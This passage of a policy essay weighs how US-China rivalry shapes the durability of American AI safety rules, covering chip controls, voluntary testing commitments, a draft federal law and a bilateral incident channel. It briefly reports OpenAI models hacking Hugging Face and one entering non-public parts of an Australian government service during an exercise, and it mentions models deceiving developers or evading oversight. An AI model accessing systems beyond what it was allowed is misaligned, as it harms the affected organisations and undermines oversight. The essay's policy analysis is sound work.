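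This complaint is reasonable, but it only partly fits the reported rules. The rules exempt developers of open models, which spares them a burden that OpenAI bears. Companies planning their first powerful closed model have the most to lose, because they don't know which tests they would face, while their larger competitors can prepare. Although the framework is voluntary, this disadvantage could matter if government agencies or insurers come to expect a review.

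Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires evidence that the industry acted deliberately to gain the advantage. The large companies got a private preview, but no public evidence shows that they asked the White House to keep the framework secret.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the agreement's main goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control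 Deadlines* (2026), but they face no legal penalty if they don't.

### A federal law for frontier developers

Some members of Congress want binding rules. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to collect comments before introducing a bill.

The draft applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish a plan explaining how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The plan would also cover the security of unreleased models and the risk of a model evading human oversight. Companies that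 break the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The sponsors of the Obernolte-Trahan draft rely only lightly on international rivalry. Obernolte wanted to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted it to set the global standard. Neither mentioned China when announcing the draft, and the harms it defines aren't specific to any country. By contrast, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls China "our foremost enemy" in his statement in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If relations with China improved, the case for the draft would hardly change, but Moolenaar's case for chip controls would be much weaker.

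The draft would also benefit AI companies by overriding, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Companies have complained for years about different rules in different states, so they might accept federal duties in exchange for the override. The bargain resembles those Yandle described, except that some of the Baptists, in this case advocacy groups, have rejected it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the override.

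If Congress passed the draft with no end date for the federal duties, the companies' main benefit would end after three years while their duties continued. This would be an unusually clear test of whether companies turn against a law once they lose their main benefit from it.

### Instability while the motive is strong

Four years of chip controls show that a strong motive isn't enough to keep a rule stable. Concern about China did not fade in 2025, yet the administration repeatedly loosened the controls. One reason is that the same concern can justify both selling chips and withholding them. Another is that most American chipmakers lose money when the government tightens the controls, as exporters did under CoCom. Few companies defended the rules, apart from those that wanted first claim on the chips.

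The core controls have nevertheless lasted. Presidents of both parties have kept the most advanced chips from China since 2022, and Congress is now close to putting a temporary version of that policy into law. The reversals have mostly concerned which less advanced chips to ban and how hard officials should work to prevent evasion.

The measures with the most safety content have done worse. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, and the control on model weights never took effect. Their purpose may not be the reason, because both came from a Democratic president whose successor was a Republican, and neither was a statute. The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek is the only rule in this section already written into a statute, and it is not quite a year old.

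## What would easing or sharpening the rivalry do to AI safety rules?

The United States loosened its chip controls several times while its rivalry with China was intense, then tightened them in November 2026, three days before a friendly summit. So AI rules don't simply strengthen when relations are bad and weaken when they are good. To predict their future, we need to know how the rivalry affects safety rules, and people disagree about that.

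### Sponsor, excuse or shared danger

One view is that fear of China is the strongest source of political support AI safety is likely to get. Most people who worry about dangerous AI have no financial stake in rules against it, whereas defence and intelligence officials have large budgets and influence in both parties. These officials want to find out before an enemy does whether a model can break into a power grid, and they want developers to protect its weights from theft. School desegregation offers some precedent. In Dudziak's history, diplomats who worried about America's image supported a cause they might otherwise have ignored.

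A lead over China could also give American developers time to be cautious. If safety tests delay each new model by a month, they use up a twelfth of a one-year lead but a third of a three-month lead. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

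But companies don't have to use their lead this way. Security officials also worry more about what enemies could do with a model than about whether it deceives its users. They may settle for denying chips to China, which requires no safety tests.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that politicians and companies mostly invoke China as a reason to regulate less. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation said the United States would otherwise lose the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, if rules slow innovation, and if the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost safety takes away.

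Abiri disputes all of this. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Deregulation may also give enemies better tools for propaganda and make biological weapons accessible to small groups.

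Abiri thinks a country that deregulates harms its own security. This goes further than the usual account of an arms race, in which each country gains by speeding up but both would be better off if neither did. If Abiri is right, the United States should regulate without waiting for China.

The rapid spread of AI also counts against Abiri's argument. If Chinese developers can match American abilities within months, an American rule on its own will delay the danger by only months. The two per cent gap may be misleading too, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a test. Tesla profited from strict fuel-economy rules but could not keep the fines for breaking them in place. Companies also fought regulation long before they worried about China, as DuPont did in the 1970s. Easing the rivalry would remove one of their arguments against rules but leave most of their reasons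 for opposing them.

Other people hope that shared danger will sustain rules between the two countries, because an AI that escaped human control or helped terrorists make a weapon would threaten both. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that unless both sides adopt shared guardrails, each may create more insecurity by seeking technological advantage. The direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a precedent, since it outlived the Soviet Union.

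That line did not require either side to give up a weapon, though, and slowing down AI would mean giving up something both countries want. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take aggressive action together because they value AI for competition.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The current talks resulted from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Officials held their first session in September, around the time Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York.

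Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to work on crisis communications between their militaries.

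According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, public statements about the agreement do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

Chinese negotiators apparently hoped to settle some of this in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, lists decisions the governments still need to make, including which risks count as major, how quickly a government must report an incident, and what happens if it doesn't. Unofficial talks have helped prepare for some of these decisions. American and Chinese experts met in Dubai in November 2025 to discuss a system for ranking AI risks and what each side means by "loss of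 control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

It is unclear whether the separate session planned for November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising an exchange only "by November 2026", so the Shenzhen meeting may have replaced the separate session.

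The leaders did reach an understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke of agreeing on some minimum safeguards for AI, but said the two men had not defined them.

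In public, Trump has consistently opposed new regulation. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. The incident channel fits both positions because it requires nothing of companies. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that alerts help only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

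The talks may also be fragile. China seemed to treat earlier official talks on AI as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the Americans treated them as a way to manage risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If China sees the new talks the same way, a quarrel over something else could end them. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

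### When other countries suspect the motive

China is also seeking support from other countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, says the organization appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies don't dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

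A suspicion like Pakistan's can stop even a good rule from spreading. A government deciding whether to copy a foreign rule often cannot judge the danger itself, so it has to consider whether the rule's sponsor is honest. Suppose a testing requirement would cost a country 5 and be worth 10 if the danger is real. If its officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that the danger is real, the expected benefit is 6 and they adopt the rule. If they then notice that the sponsor's own companies would profit, they may lower their estimate to 40 per cent, which reduces the expected benefit to 4, and reject the rule.

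Some suspicion is reasonable. The Commerce Department runs both the chip controls and CAISI, the office that tests Chinese models, so a foreign official may wonder whether CAISI's warning about DeepSeek is meant to help American competitors, even though the security problems are real. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for extensive testing, and Roytburg observes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet such requirements.

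Restrictions can also hinder safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Clement Delangue, who runs the company, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had prevented his team from using them for its defence, so it used an open model from China. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the problem he describes is plausible.

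Safety rules can spread even when other countries suspect the motives behind them. Some Europeans suspected that the United States wanted limits on CFCs so that American companies could sell substitutes, but the ozone treaty still spread. It bound American producers too, gave poorer countries money and extra time, and dealt with damage that scientists in many countries could measure for themselves. A safety test for both American and Chinese models could win trust in similar ways, especially if other countries helped run it. American officials would have as much reason to distrust a standard from China's new organisation as others would have to distrust an American one.

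### Testing four AI rules

The earlier cases suggest asking four questions about any rule: who has already spent money because of it, who could cancel it, whether a rival could adopt it, and what other purpose could sustain it. The table gives the answers for three existing kinds of rule and one that Congress has not passed.

| Rule | Who has sunk costs | Who could cancel it | Could China adopt it? | Other purposes |
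|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Chinese chipmakers, which gain from strict limits, and Asian data centres, which lose from them | The president, except for any limits Congress writes into law | No, because China is the target | Human rights; bargaining over trade |
| Voluntary testing before release | AI companies with testing teams | The president, or any company by withdrawing | Yes | Cybersecurity; reassuring customers and insurers |
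| Bans on Chinese models in government | Almost nobody, since agencies can switch models cheaply | Each state or agency; Congress for the Pentagon's ban | Only by banning American models | Protecting government data |
| A federal duty to report incidents | Nobody yet | Congress | Yes | Public safety; learning from accidents |

We infer the predictions below from the historical cases. We use "thaw" to mean several years of better relations and a lasting trade agreement, and "sharper race" to mean something like a collapse of the trade truce or a crisis over Taiwan.

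A thaw would probably weaken the chip licences, starting with chips below the top tier. This has already partly happened. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States eased controls on chips such as the H200 as relations improved, but kept them strict for the most advanced ones. Few American companies would defend the licences, just as few defended CoCom. Officials would probably keep the legal powers behind the licences, though, as they did after CoCom closed.

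If the rivalry sharpened, we would expect tighter chip limits and more of them in statute, but the limits might matter less. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. American controls help Chinese chipmakers by keeping competitors out of their market, much as Minnesota's ban on Sunday liquor sales helped the stores across the bridge in Wisconsin. If those chipmakers catch up, China will no longer need the chips that the licences restrict.

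The effect on voluntary testing is harder to predict, because the rivalry gives officials reasons both to test models and to hurry. If the rivalry eased, delays would be more acceptable, but security officials could become less interested in the results. Companies would still have testing teams and customers who want reassurance, so testing would probably continue with less government involvement. If the United States and China do exchange testing methods, officials would have a new reason to stay involved.

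If the rivalry sharpened, the government would probably keep testing whether models can hack or help make weapons, but with more secrecy and less patience. It would be more likely to neglect tests of whether models deceive their developers, because these take time and have less obvious military benefit. No statute requires any of this testing, so it could shrink without a public decision.

The bans on Chinese models in government would probably survive an easing of the rivalry. Like the Jackson-Vanik amendment in Central Asia, they do very little harm to influential Americans, and repeal would mostly benefit foreign companies. Agencies might, however, allow more exceptions or replace the bans with security tests open to models from any country. A sharper rivalry would probably extend the bans to more government contractors.

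A federal duty to report incidents would probably be the most durable of the four, because its purpose does not depend on China, compliance would be fairly cheap, and only Congress could repeal it. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, although the Obernolte-Trahan draft would temporarily override this requirement. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

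The US-China incident channel would give an American reporting duty an extra use, because the US government can warn another country about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has disclosed one incident involving another country's systems, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026.

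Such a duty may be harder to pass than to keep, because no industry stands to profit from it. Once it became law, the main danger would be that it was weakened until it had little effect. For example, if it covered only incidents that cause at least $1 billion in damage, companies might go years without reporting anything. If the rivalry eased, China could adopt a similar duty and share some of its reports. If the rivalry sharpened, the American duty would probably survive, but the government might classify the reports and stop warning China.

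### Where the comparison breaks down

AI changes much faster than ships or coal plants. The load-line conventions of 1930 and 1966 were 36 years apart, whereas the main American chip rules have changed seven times in about four years. Sunk costs therefore protect AI rules for less time. In the earlier invented example, investment that took ten years to wear out let firms block repeal for about three years and four months. If AI companies' investment in meeting a rule became obsolete in two years, they could block repeal for only eight months. A duty to report serious harm should go out of date more slowly than a limit on chip performance, because its wording need not refer to any particular technology.

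Compliance with AI safety rules is also harder to verify. A port official can see a load line, and scientists can detect illegal CFC production by measuring the air, but outsiders have no such way to tell whether a company skipped a safety test. Chips are easier to count and large data centres are easier to find, so governments can check a rule that denies chips to a rival more easily than a promise to use computing power safely, although smugglers evade such rules too.

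Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's promises. Until they can verify them, each government will have to police its own companies. Members of the bribery convention already do this, and many of them hardly enforce the convention.

The rivalry may also last for decades. CoCom survived for 45 years, but for almost all of that time the Cold War gave its members a reason to keep it. Chip licences could last as long without anyone learning whether they would outlive the rivalry. They could also lose their purpose before the rivalry ends, if China no longer needs American chips.

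Most of the older rules could lapse for a time and still be useful later. Congress could still revive the ban on forced-labour goods after it had gone unused for 15 years. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to restore a lapsed rule, so for the most dangerous models, continuous enforcement over the next few years matters more than whether a rule is still law in 2060.
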